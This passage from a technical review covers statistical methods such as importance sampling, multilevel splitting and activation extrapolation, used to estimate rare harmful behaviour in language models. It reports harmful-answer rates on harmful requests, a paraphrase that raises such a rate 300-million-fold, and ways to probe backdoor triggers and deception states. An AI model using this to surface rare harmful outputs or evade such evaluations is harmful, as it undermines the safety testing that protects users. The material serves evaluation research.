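Stronger steering makes the rare event appear more often in the samples, but it also makes the importance weights vary more, because the steered model's text drifts away from what the original model would write. Angell and colleagues limit this drift in two ways. One is the token-by-token mixing described above. The other is to let the steered model write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest, so each later token contributes a ratio of exactly 1 to the weight. They choose the settings using a tenth of the prompts, then use the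 same proposal for every prompt.

The tests covered five models and 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. Sampling from the steered proposals matched the estimates from these 10,000 answers while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000. The method also worked for harmless requests that might lead a model to flatter the user or make up facts. The gain was largest for the rarest behaviours.

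The evidence doesn't cover rates much below one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 samples contain one harmful answer on average, and finding exactly one is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests that produced no harmful answers from the comparison, so they didn't check the rarest events.

Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about making people feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the riskiest paraphrase, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, which is 300 million times higher. The higher figure is credible, because they confirmed by ordinary sampling that the paraphrases with the highest estimates do produce harmful answers sooner.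 The lower one is much less certain, because the proposal could have missed the main route to a harmful answer, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to rule that out. Either way, a low estimate for one wording is little evidence that the model will respond safely when the next user asks for the same thing in different words.

Liu and colleagues independently tested the method as a rival to their own and got weaker results. On requests for disinformation, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer 2.6% of the time, and the proposal did so on only 2.3% of draws, so it didn't make the event more common. The 1,024 draws had an effective sample size of about 6, whereas 1,024 naive draws would have contained about 27 equally weighted harmful answers. For requests about illegal goods, the average estimate was more than twice the true rate of 0.25%. These figures come from only five runs each, and a 2.6%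 event isn't rare enough to need importance sampling, but they do show that a proposal's benefit depends on tuning it well for the prompt.

### Proposals made by changing a model's weights

Angell and colleagues need examples of the target behaviour to build and tune their proposals. Getting those examples is the original problem if nobody has yet seen the behaviour arise unprompted. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training a copy of the model as the proposal, using a substitute signal that rises as the event becomes more likely. They penalise the copy for departing too far from the original model's token probabilities, and adjust the strength of the penalty during training according to the effective sample size.

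The substitute signal may be broader than the event but should not be narrower. If the event is an agent deleting data after gaining permissions it shouldn't have, a signal that rewards any attempt to delete data will waste draws on failed attempts, which count as zero. But rewarding only one kind of deletion will leave the other kinds undersampled, and the penalty cannot correct that.

Most of their tests use an artificial event, the appearance of a given token somewhere in a continuation of 10, 30 or 50 tokens. They chose it because they could find its true probability without waiting for the token to appear. At every step of an ordinary text, the model assigns the token a probability of coming next, and adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate. With about a million texts, they could estimate a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ to within about 1%.

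On GPT-2 Small, with 50-token continuations and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, importance sampling needed about 1,100 draws to get within a factor of ten of the truth in 95% of runs, while naive sampling needed about 92 million. Even including training time, importance sampling reduced computing time more than 800-fold at each of the three continuation lengths. With 128 draws per estimate, one estimate in twenty was still off by more than a factor of about 15.

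The gains shrink as events get more complicated. When three tokens had to appear in a set order within ten tokens, the best saving in computing time was 35-fold, and when they could appear in any order it was 11-fold. Those events were more common, at a few in a million, which accounts for some of the drop. But allowing any order also gives the event more ways to happen, and the proposal has to cover them. For the most common of these events, training the proposal took far more computation than simply counting would have. An instance of deception could take many more forms than three tokens in any order, so 11-fold is probably a better guide to the saving to expect than 800-fold.

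Yang and colleagues also ran the method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, which samples texts by repeatedly cutting one off at a random point and having the model regenerate the rest. For a token with probability 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, it estimated 6.0 × 10⁻⁴. For three tokens with probabilities below 1 in 100,000, it found no instances in 128,000 texts. This kind of method can miss the event entirely and still pass the standard test of whether it has run long enough.

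### Thirty times fewer rollouts

Pernice and Aranguri describe an alternative in a forum report, *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (a rollout is one sampled answer). They also start from a less safe variant of a model, but instead of reweighting its answers, they blend its logits with the original model's in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request and plot the logarithm of that rate against the original model's share of the blend. The points lie roughly on a straight line, which they extend to the original model to estimate its rate.

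The figure of 30 measures how well the method ranks prompts, not how close its estimates are to the true probabilities. The ranking would be the same if every estimate were a hundred times too low. Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100 rollouts, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as naive sampling did with 30 times as many rollouts, and better than importance sampling did. Their importance sampling baseline also drew every answer from the less safe variant, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found so important.

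A straight line will give too low an estimate if the less safe variant nearly always fails by route A and the original nearly always by route B, because the line will follow A and miss B. Importance sampling would still reach the right answer with enough draws, but more rollouts would make the line more precise without correcting this error.

### From outputs to internal events

The methods so far estimate how often a model produces some output. The extension to internal states below is based on reasoning from the importance sampling identity, not on experiments.

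The identity holds for any event that the text x determines, and x determines the model's activations, so the tester can replace the test on the output with a threshold on a feature or probe. Let s(x) be the probe's score when the original model processes x, and let f(x) be 1 if s(x) exceeds a threshold c. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. Parulekar and Liu already treat Wu and Hilton's event as a condition on activations, since a model outputs a given token exactly when its final-layer activations fall in a certain region. A probe threshold defines a region at some other layer.

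The input-search methods, ITGIS and MHIS, only need to use the gradient of the probe's score instead of the gradient of a logit. The model itself does not change.

If the proposal alters the model, the tester needs the extra step of running each sampled text through the original model and reading the probe there, because steering changes the activations being measured. Suppose ordinary text scores around 0 on a linear probe, the threshold is 2, and steering adds 3 to the score of every text. A probe read inside the steered model would fire on nearly every draw. The importance weights average 1 over all draws from a proposal that covers the reference distribution, so the expected estimate would be close to 100%, even if the original model crosses the threshold once in a million texts. The weights correct for how often the proposal draws each text, but not for the altered activations. Retraining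 the model causes a similar problem, since a probe fitted to the original may respond to something else in the retrained copy.

The solution is to replay each sampled text through the original model and apply the probe there. This gives the same activations (apart from rounding) as if the original model had written the text itself, because a transformer does the same computation on a token whether it sampled the token or was given it. The replay adds almost no computation, because the tester already has to run the original model over the text to find R(x) for the weight, and can record the activations in the same pass. The replay has to cover every token the model wrote, including any written-out reasoning, and start from the beginning even if the steered model wrote only the opening. Otherwise the steered model's stored activations from the opening would affect everything after it.

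The weight for an internal event can cover fewer tokens than the weight for a property of the finished answer. If the event is the probe's score crossing the threshold at any point, it has occurred once the first crossing happens, so the tester can leave later tokens out of the weight without introducing bias. In the earlier example of tokens that are each 10% less likely, a crossing at token 20 would have a weight of about 7 instead of 14,000.

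Replay also limits how much steering can help, because steering is useful only if it produces text that leads the original model into a deceptive state. A steered model might enter that state and still write the same text it would have written honestly. When the original model processes that text on replay, the probe correctly does not fire, and the tester is no closer to finding an instance of the state.

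Even a perfect estimate would give only the rate at which the probe fires, which may differ greatly from the rate of the state it was built to detect. The proposal is also likely to favor some forms of that state over others. For example, a steering vector built from staged lies will make similar lies common in the proposal but may leave other kinds of deception almost as rare as before. If those other kinds make up most of the true cases, routes A and B apply again, and the tester will usually get a stable, precise estimate that is far too low.

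## Splitting: reaching a rare event through intermediate stages

Splitting breaks a rare event into stages, each common enough to estimate by counting, and multiplies the estimated probabilities. Unlike importance sampling, it keeps the reference distribution.

The method needs a progress score, a number that ranks cases by how near they seem to the target event. For the very long answers that Eshra and colleagues studied, the score s is the number of tokens in the answer, and the event occurs when s reaches 20,000. The tester picks a series of rising levels, the last of which is the event itself. A case that reaches one level has also reached all the lower ones, so the probability of the event factors exactly. With three levels:

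p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ | s ≥ L₂)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a tenth of prompts lead to answers of at least 2,000 tokens, a tenth of those to at least 8,000, and a tenth of those to at least 20,000. The event then has a probability of one in a thousand, although each factor is one in ten.

Estimating the later factors takes a supply of cases that have already passed the earlier levels. Adaptive multilevel splitting builds that supply from the survivors of each stage:

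1. Draw N cases (the "particles") from the reference distribution.
2. Score each particle.
3. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the particles, say a tenth, reach it.
4. Discard the rest.
5. Copy survivors at random until there are N particles again.
6. Move each copy by making small random changes, under an accept-or-reject rule that keeps the particles distributed like reference cases above the current level. The rule always rejects a change that takes a particle back below that level.
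7. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the target event, then multiply the shares.

Without the moves, the later stages could only choose among the N original cases, and the method would do no better than naive sampling.

The levels are "adaptive" because the particles determine them. A tester can also fix the levels in advance, but then has to decide how many copies to make of each particle that reaches the next level. *A Splitting Method for SDE Terminal-Law Estimation* (2026) cites a 1999 analysis in which Glasserman and colleagues favour keeping the expected number of particles steady. If one particle in ten reaches the next level, the tester would make ten copies of each survivor. The amount of computation grows at every stage if the tester makes many more copies than that, and the population dies out if the tester makes many fewer.

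*Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026) traces splitting to Kahn and Harris in 1951. In 2001, Au and Beck developed subset simulation, a version of splitting for estimating small failure probabilities in engineering. Eshra and colleagues use this version. Each of their particles is a list of 200 random numbers that determines a prompt. To move a particle, they nudge its numbers, convert them into a new prompt, run the model on it, and keep the change only if the answer is still long enough. In 2019, Webb and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to measure how often random changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it.

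### Six stages of one tenth

Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and the levels divide it into six stages, each with a conditional probability of one tenth. With 1,000 independent particles per stage, the estimate of each stage's probability has a relative error of √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or about 9.5%. The squared relative errors of independent estimates approximately add when the estimates are multiplied, so the product has a squared relative error of 6 × 0.009 = 0.054 and a relative error of about 23%. Naive sampling would need 1/(0.000001 × 0.054), or about 18.5 million, draws to match the accuracy that splitting achieves with 6,000 particles.

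The advantage grows as the event gets rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes only three more stages, with a relative error of 28%. Naive sampling would need about 12 billion draws for the same precision.

This example assumes that the particles at every stage are independent draws from the cases above the current level. In practice, the particles at each later stage start as copies of about 100 survivors and become independent only if the moves change them enough. If the moves barely change them, each later stage is only as precise as one with roughly 100 independent particles instead of 1,000, and the overall error rises to about 68% or more.

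The moves also require extra evaluations, because the tester has to score the particle again after each one. With ten moves per particle at each of the five later stages, the total is 51,000 evaluations, still about 360 times fewer than naive sampling. With 900 moves per particle, the total is 4.5 million, only about four times fewer.

Even long runs of moves may not connect separate ways of reaching the event. For example, the agent can mislead its user by stating something false or by leaving something out. Deceptive omissions would score high, but if nearly all similar cases score low, the early stages will discard those cases and leave no particle close enough to find the omissions. The survivors will all be false statements, and the estimate will usually be too low. This is the same under-coverage problem as before, but a misleading score causes it instead of a poor proposal.

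### Splitting in activation space

Webb and colleagues could change an image slightly by adding noise, but the smallest possible change to a prompt replaces a whole token. Parulekar and Liu avoid this problem by splitting activations instead of prompts. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), estimates the probability that a random prompt leads a model to output a given token. They use Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

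They first run 65,536 random prompts through the model and record the final-layer activations from which it computes its logits. A few of the 512 dimensions vary far more than the others, so a step that is small relative to the variation in one dimension would be large relative to the variation in another. Whitening fixes this by shifting, rotating and rescaling the activations so that every coordinate has mean zero, variance one and no correlation with the rest.

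The progress score is the target token's logit minus the highest logit of any other token (the logit margin). It is negative for nearly all prompts, and the event occurs when it reaches zero.

The accept-or-reject rule needs a formula for the probability of each activation, and nobody has one for the activations that real prompts produce. Parulekar and Liu therefore substitute a fitted distribution, which they call the prior. It treats the whitened coordinates as independent and gives each one a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the Gaussian. With the five degrees of freedom they chose, a coordinate has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 5.9, compared with about two in a billion under a standard Gaussian.

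Each move adds random noise and a small push along the gradient of the prior. This push is towards ordinary activations, not the target token, so only the rising levels drive the particles to the event. A run uses 2,000 particles, keeps the top 40% at each stage and makes 900 moves per particle before the next stage. Reaching a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 stages.

If all of this works perfectly, it gives the event's probability *under the prior*. This equals the probability under real prompts only if the prior matches the real activations in the region where the event happens. The calibration prompts provide little information about that region because the event is too rare to appear among them.

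Parulekar and Liu's tests suggest that this mismatch causes most of the error. When they repeated runs for the same token, the estimates typically varied by a factor of 1.3 or less. Across tokens, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude (factors of about 5 to more than 1,000), depending on the model and the prompts. They had deliberately added some of the worst tokens to three of the ten settings. Getting similar estimates from repeated runs is therefore almost no evidence that the estimates are accurate.

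They also varied the prior on 12 tokens, with prompts made of random hexadecimal strings. With a Gaussian prior, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The count fell to six with ten degrees of freedom, one with five, and none with three. Giving the coordinates a shared tail, so that extreme values tend to occur together, also removed the one bad estimate at five degrees of freedom. On the two other kinds of prompt they tested, the choice of prior made little difference. A tester can't tell in advance which kind of prompt they have, but Parulekar and Liu showed one practical way to choose a prior. They tuned theirs on tokens common enough to check by naive sampling.

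On the full benchmark, GA-AMLS largely avoided the zero estimates that importance sampling produced. The closest competing method was QLD, which extrapolates from ordinary activations. On a measure that treats overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS's average loss was 3.9 times lower than QLD's on the one-layer model and 1.7 times lower on the four-layer model. The two methods nearly tied on the two-layer model, but only because GA-AMLS did so badly on the hexadecimal strings. The ranking reverses if underestimates count for much more than overestimates. GA-AMLS's advantage was clearest for the rarest tokens.

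GA-AMLS is slow. One estimate on the two-layer model took 408 seconds, against 72 and 132 seconds for the two importance-sampling methods and 1.3 for QLD. That estimate takes roughly as many arithmetic operations as running the model on seven or eight million random prompts. A naive sample of that size would contain seven or eight instances of a one-in-a-million token, enough for a relative error of about 36%, and the same sample could be used for every target token. It would almost certainly contain no instances of a one-in-a-billion token, so GA-AMLS is worth the computation for tokens that rare. GA-AMLS should also compare better on large models, because its moves rerun only the final step of the computation, but Parulekar and Liu tested nothing with more than four layers.

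A tester could estimate how often a detector fires by replacing the logit margin with the detector's score minus its threshold. Splitting would be unnecessary for a single linear probe, because under GA-AMLS's prior the probe's score is a weighted sum of independent numbers, whose tail a computer can calculate directly. Splitting would be more useful for an event with several conditions, such as a deception probe firing while a fiction probe does not.

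Some activations that the moves produce may not correspond to any prompt. Parulekar and Liu try to limit this by fitting the prior to real activations, but they describe the problem as a fundamental limitation of working in activation space. They recommend checking the results against actual inputs.

### Copying partial answers

Liu and colleagues apply splitting while a model is writing its answer. Their method, Weighted Ensemble sampling, comes from molecular simulation. Because the model picks each token at random, two copies of the same opening soon become different answers, so the method doesn't need the moves.

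Splitting works for any process that a tester can pause and resume with fresh randomness, a condition set out in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026). Generating plain text easily meets this condition. For an agent halfway through tidying an inbox, the tester must also be able to copy the inbox, because otherwise one copy of the agent may delete a message that another copy needs.

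The method starts N answers to one prompt, each with a weight of 1/N. Every few tokens, it sorts the partial answers into groups and resamples each group, usually to the same size. The new members share their group's total weight equally. For example, suppose 990 of 1,000 partial stories are cheerful and 10 are sinister. After resampling, each group has 500 members. There are now 50 times as many sinister stories to continue, each with a fiftieth of the weight that a sinister story had before. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers in which the event occurs.

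The estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups. A partial answer with weight w, in a group with total weight W and n places, has a w/W chance of filling each place, and each place carries a weight of W/n. Its expected weight after redrawing is n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w, the same as before. Poor groups can still make individual runs much less reliable.

Ideally, each group would contain partial answers that are about equally likely to lead to the event. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, the method in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), uses this kind of forward-looking information to steer generation, but it spent most of its samples on training when Liu and colleagues compared it with their own method. Their method requires no training. It averages the model's activations over the tokens written so far and uses a standard clustering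 algorithm to sort the partial answers into 12 groups. Later in the answer, it switches to grouping them by the same score that defines the event.

Their main test used a small model trained on children's stories. They gave it an opening about a girl who tries to open a huge old cabinet, and estimated how often the next 20 tokens would score at least 3 on a toxicity classifier. About a million naive samples gave a reference value of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each run had 14,336 partial stories. The table compares three ways of grouping them with naive sampling on the same budget. The figures for naive sampling are calculated from the reference value.

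| Grouping | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero | Gain over naive sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden representations, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% | 2.16 |
| Toxicity only | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.79 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% | 0.38 |
| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% | 0.18 |
| None (naive sampling) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% | 1 |

The gain is how many times fewer samples a method needs than naive sampling for the same precision. Grouping by toxicity alone needs about 2.6 times more samples than naive sampling. The best grouping needs about half as many as naive sampling, which is a real but small improvement. A single run with the best grouping is still typically off by about 160%, so getting the relative error down to 10% would take around 260 runs, or 3.7 million partial stories.

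Even the 2.16 is uncertain. It depends on the spread of about 40 runs, a few of which probably had very high estimates, and it is the best result from many groupings that Liu and colleagues tried. The reference value is also uncertain, with a relative error of about 28%, because it is based on only about 13 toxic stories. It is therefore partly luck that the averages came so close to it (within 1% for one grouping).

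One of their examples, from a different opening, suggests why toxicity alone works badly as a progress score. A story about a stubborn donkey scored −1.2 after four tokens and −4.1 after eight, then climbed to 0.7, 6.3 and finally 9.3, well past that test's threshold of 7. A story about a silly mouse was ahead of it after 12 tokens, at 1.4, but finished at 1.5. Halfway through, the score was a poor guide to which story would reach the target event. The judge also needs checking, because the text it scored at 9.3 was about a donkey who wanted to put his head out of a hole and kick it.

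The results depend heavily on the settings. With that opening, the average estimate was off by 10% with 12 groups but by 91% with 16. Some of this difference may be noise, but a tester who doesn't know the true probability can't tell which setting gives the closest estimate.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their method beat both of the other methods that build proposals, but it's less clear that it beat naive sampling. For the disinformation request, which had a true rate of 2.6%, the average of five runs was 14% too low, while the average of five naive runs of the same size would typically be off by about 9%. For the request about illegal goods, which had a rate of 0.25%, the average was off by 26%, compared with about 28% for naive sampling, typically.

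A clearer advantage is that the samples remain useful if the definition of the event changes. In the rhinoceros test, the importance sampling estimate was about 60% too low at the lowest threshold, while Weighted Ensemble sampling with hidden representations was off by only 1 to 2%. All its text comes from the original model, so the samples still include the milder stories. Someone who expects to revise their definition of deception might prefer Weighted Ensemble sampling for this reason alone.

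### Pulling a chain towards the event

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* also uses a progress score, but without levels or copies. A chain of texts evolves by repeated cutting and regeneration, under a rule that favours high scores. In the long run, the chain visits each text x in proportion to

R(x) × exp(λ s(x))

where λ controls how strongly the score pulls. The pull increases in ten steps, so that the chain adapts gradually. Because the pulled distributions overlap, a reweighting method can combine texts from all ten with ordinary samples and recover probabilities under the original model.

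The test estimated how often another small children's-story model writes hard-to-read text, as measured by a standard readability formula. With about 400 million tokens each, the chains reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than naive sampling could. Some estimates far out in the tail changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran for twice as long, so they are probably accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

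A chain can drop to a lower score and climb back by another route, whereas a splitting particle can never fall below its current level. That should help when the event can happen in several unrelated ways. But a chain doesn't directly count how many cases pass each stage. Its accuracy also depends on whether it has run long enough, which is hard to check, as Yang and colleagues' test showed.

The chains also produced text that raised the score in an unintended way. The readability formula counts letters per word, and one of the highest-scoring texts gave a character a name ending in "ru" repeated dozens of times. Using a probe as a progress score could likewise lead to strange text that scores high on the probe without involving any deception.

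### When the score stays flat

Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a particular ten-digit code, and the tester draws codes at random. The probability of drawing that code is one in ten billion. If the progress score rises with each correct leading digit, splitting can find the digits one at a time, in ten stages that each have probability one tenth. With 1,000 independent particles per stage, the estimate has a relative error of 30%.

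If the score doesn't change until all ten digits are right, every particle ties and there is no intermediate level to set. In practice, the scores will differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the code. The method will then select particles based on those differences, and the running estimate will fall tenfold at every stage without the particles getting any closer to the code. Finding the code still takes about ten billion draws on average, as with naive sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* notes that its chains have the same difficulty, and that when a property is almost always zero, the tester has to construct a smoother substitute that correlates with it.

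Whether a hidden trigger gives partial credit depends on how the model recognises it. A model triggered by a factor of RSA-2048, which it checks by division, gives none, because a number with one wrong digit fails the check just as any other wrong number does. Splitting is more promising for the model triggered by five correct details of future news, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance. If the score rises with each correct detail, five stages with 100,000 independent particles each would give a relative error of about 22%, while naive sampling would need 20 quadrillion draws for the same accuracy.

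The model's outputs may not provide such a score, since a model that misbehaves only after all five details have appeared could behave perfectly after four. Its activations might provide one if they track the evidence that training is over and a probe can read this from them. The toxic-story test is modest evidence that internal representations can be used to predict where a text is heading before this is clear from the text itself. But neither Liu and colleagues nor Parulekar and Liu tested a model with a hidden trigger, and building the probe would require examples of a model assigning increasing probability to training having ended.

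Splitting in activation space avoids the flat score because the logit margin varies smoothly with the activations, but its estimate can be wrong when the harmful output depends on a trigger. Suppose one direction in activation space is active only when the ten-digit code is present. The 65,536 calibration prompts probably don't include the code, so their activations don't vary along that direction, and the fitted prior gives almost no probability to activations far along it. The particles may still reach the harmful output through some other combination of activations, which real prompts may never produce. Multiplying the stage probabilities would then give an estimate unrelated to how often prompts contain the code.

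## Estimating the tail without observing the event

The probability of an event is sometimes easy to estimate even when nobody can find an input that causes it. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that hashes its prompt with SHA-256, which produces 256 bits that look random. Treating each bit as a fair coin toss gives a probability of about one in 10⁷⁷ for any given hash, but the fastest known way to find a prompt with that hash is to try about 10⁷⁷ prompts.

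Suppose a model misbehaves only when the hash of its prompt begins with 30 zeros, which has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. A million random prompts would almost certainly include no such prompt. Neither gradients nor a progress score would help find one, because changing a single letter scrambles the whole hash. But someone who found the rule in the model's weights would know the probability immediately.

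That answer assumes that SHA-256 behaves like a random function, which nobody has proved. It can also be wrong for a particular set of prompts. If the reference distribution contained only a billion equally likely prompts, there would be about a 40% chance that none of them triggered the model, and the true probability would then be zero.

There are three main ways to estimate the probability of an event that no sample contains:

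- Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the activations that ordinary prompts produce, and reads the rare event's probability from its tail. (GA-AMLS does this too, using splitting to measure the tail.)
- Calculation from the weights starts with a description of the input distribution and works out what each layer does to it, without running any inputs.
- Extrapolation from the worst cases gives every tested input a continuous risk score, and extends the pattern among the highest scores to larger samples.

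### Recombining ordinary activations

Wu and Hilton's main method of activation extrapolation is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It works as follows:

1. Run n random prompts through the model and record the final-layer activations. Wu and Hilton used 65,536 prompts.
2. Whiten the activations, as GA-AMLS does, which leaves their coordinates uncorrelated.
3. Find the point closest to the origin at which the model would output the target token. If the whitened activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest activation that produces the token.
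4. Split each recorded activation into a part *a*, which lies along the direction of that point, and a part *b*, which is everything else. In these models *a* covers one dimension and *b* the other 511.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, including those from different prompts. This turns n real activations into n² synthetic ones, or about 4.3 billion.
6. Report the share of synthetic activations at which the target token has the highest logit.

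A computer can do the last step without checking all 4.3 billion pairs. For any given *b*, the values of *a* that produce the token form a single interval, so the computer can sort the *a* values once and look up how many fall inside each *b*'s interval.

Recombining helps when the event requires two unusual values at once. Suppose the model outputs the token when *a* + *b* is very large, treating both as single numbers with Gaussian distributions. A sample may contain one prompt with a high *a* and another with a high *b* but none with both, and QLD can combine the two. If *a* and *b* contribute equally to an event with probability one in a billion, QLD needs only about 32,000 prompts to get an estimate above zero, compared with about a billion for naive sampling. If *b* counts twice as much as *a*, QLD needs about 100,000. If only one of them matters, QLD has no advantage, because the synthetic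 activations only reuse values of it from the real ones.

### Uncorrelated is not independent

Combining parts from different prompts is valid only if *a* and *b* are independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the other. Whitening guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is much weaker.

Suppose both parts are close to zero on most prompts, but on one prompt in 10,000 both become large, each with a random sign. The correlation is zero, because cases where the signs match cancel out cases where they differ. If the target token appears when both parts are large and positive, its true probability is one in 40,000. Each part is large and positive on one prompt in 20,000, so QLD would multiply the two probabilities and estimate around one in 400 million, which is 10,000 times too low. Counting how often the token appears in the same 65,536 prompts would usually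 come much closer. QLD can also overestimate. If the two parts were never large on the same prompt, they would still be uncorrelated and QLD would still estimate one in 400 million, but the true probability would be zero.

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more prompts, its accuracy improved at first but then levelled off, still below that of importance sampling. The error from an uneven split between *a* and *b* disappears with enough prompts, so it can't explain the plateau. Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption was limiting QLD's accuracy.

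Their simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), uses only the logit margin. It fits a Gaussian to the margins of ordinary prompts and reads off the probability that the margin reaches zero. For example, if the margin has a mean of −12 and a standard deviation of 2, the event is six standard deviations out, with a probability of about one in a billion. If the standard deviation were 2.2, the probability would be about 25 times higher. A sample of 65,536 prompts measures the standard deviation much more precisely than that, but it can't show that the Gaussian shape still holds six standard deviations from the mean. (In the experiments, Wu and Hilton used a related formula with four constants, which they fitted to the true probabilities.)

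The table compares both methods with importance sampling on the benchmark described earlier. As before, each number is a typical error factor, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Model | Best constant | GLD | QLD | Better of ITGIS and MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 12.7 | 11.1 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| 2 layers | 13.7 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| 4 layers | 14.0 | 12.4 | 9.3 | 5.3 |

GLD did little better than guessing the same number for every token. QLD did better, but at least one of the importance-sampling methods beat it on this measure in all 24 combinations of model and input distribution.

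QLD needs much less compute when there are many events to estimate, because it can reuse the same 65,536 model runs for every token. ITGIS and MHIS have to search again for each one, which takes at least 16.8 million runs for 256 tokens. Wu and Hilton also had a longer-term reason to study activation extrapolation. A developer could train a model to lower its estimated probability of doing harm. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, which works only on harmful inputs that someone has found, whereas activation extrapolation doesn't search for inputs and so might also reduce harms that nobody has found.

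### Calculating from the weights

After this work, the team moved to simpler networks with random weights, according to the summary of Hilton's talk. They aimed to beat sampling by using a network's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. A tester who knows this can estimate each probability separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply the estimates to get 10⁻¹⁸. Observing the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ samples. As with QLD, the estimate relies on the conditions being independent.

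In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) developed a method for estimating the average output of a particular MLP on independent Gaussian inputs without drawing any samples. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple network without the attention mechanism of a transformer. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

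The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. The third-order cumulants measure lopsidedness, among other things, and higher orders describe finer details of the shape. For a Gaussian distribution, all cumulants above the second order are zero, so they measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. The calculation has four steps:

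1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs. Every input has mean zero and variance one, and all the other cumulants are zero.
2. Update the cumulants for the matrix multiplication. This step has an exact formula. If the activations have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, multiplying by the weight matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher orders follow the same pattern with more copies of W.
3. Update them for the ReLU. This step is approximate. If a neuron's input is roughly Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, its output has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Further terms correct for covariances and departures from the Gaussian shape.
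4. Repeat for each layer, and read off the mean of the output.

This works well for wide random networks because each neuron's input is the sum of many small, nearly independent contributions. Such sums are close to Gaussian, so the higher cumulants are small and the calculation can ignore most of them. If the calculation tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

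Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the fastest version reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², where n is the width. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The theorem requires a small target error (ε² at most of order 1/n²) and polynomial fixed functions, which excludes ReLU. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so it doesn't cover every individual network.

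The experiments used ReLU activations. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times more efficient with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC notes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the method often takes longer than sampling in practice because nobody has optimised the code.

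For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether its input exceeded 3, so that the average output became a probability. They used four hidden layers, tracked cumulants up to the third order, and gave sampling about the same amount of arithmetic, enough for 5,695 samples. For probabilities around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30%. Naive sampling would have needed about six million samples to match that. Cumulant propagation still beat the alternatives at probabilities nearly 100 times lower, but at even lower probabilities no method did much better than guessing zero.

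One alternative, very similar to GLD, estimated the mean and variance from samples and assumed a Gaussian tail. Adding a third-order cumulant estimated from samples made it more accurate, and calculating the cumulants from the weights improved accuracy further. So even in a random network, where activations are nearly Gaussian, small departures from a Gaussian matter a great deal in the tail.

### From random networks to trained ones

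Estimating how often a random network's output exceeds 3 is useful for safety only if the method extends to trained networks, where its main assumption fails. Training gives the weights structure, which may make a few specific higher-order cumulants important. Tracking every higher-order cumulant isn't feasible, because a layer of 256 neurons has about 2.8 million distinct third-order cumulants and about 410 billion sixth-order ones.

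ARC's proposed solution is to give the calculation "advice" that identifies which cumulants to track, and to update that advice at each step of training. A comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the plan more generally. The estimator should need no advice for effectively random quantities, as with the random networks, but for highly structured ones the advice has to explain the structure. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that would let a calculation match or beat sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

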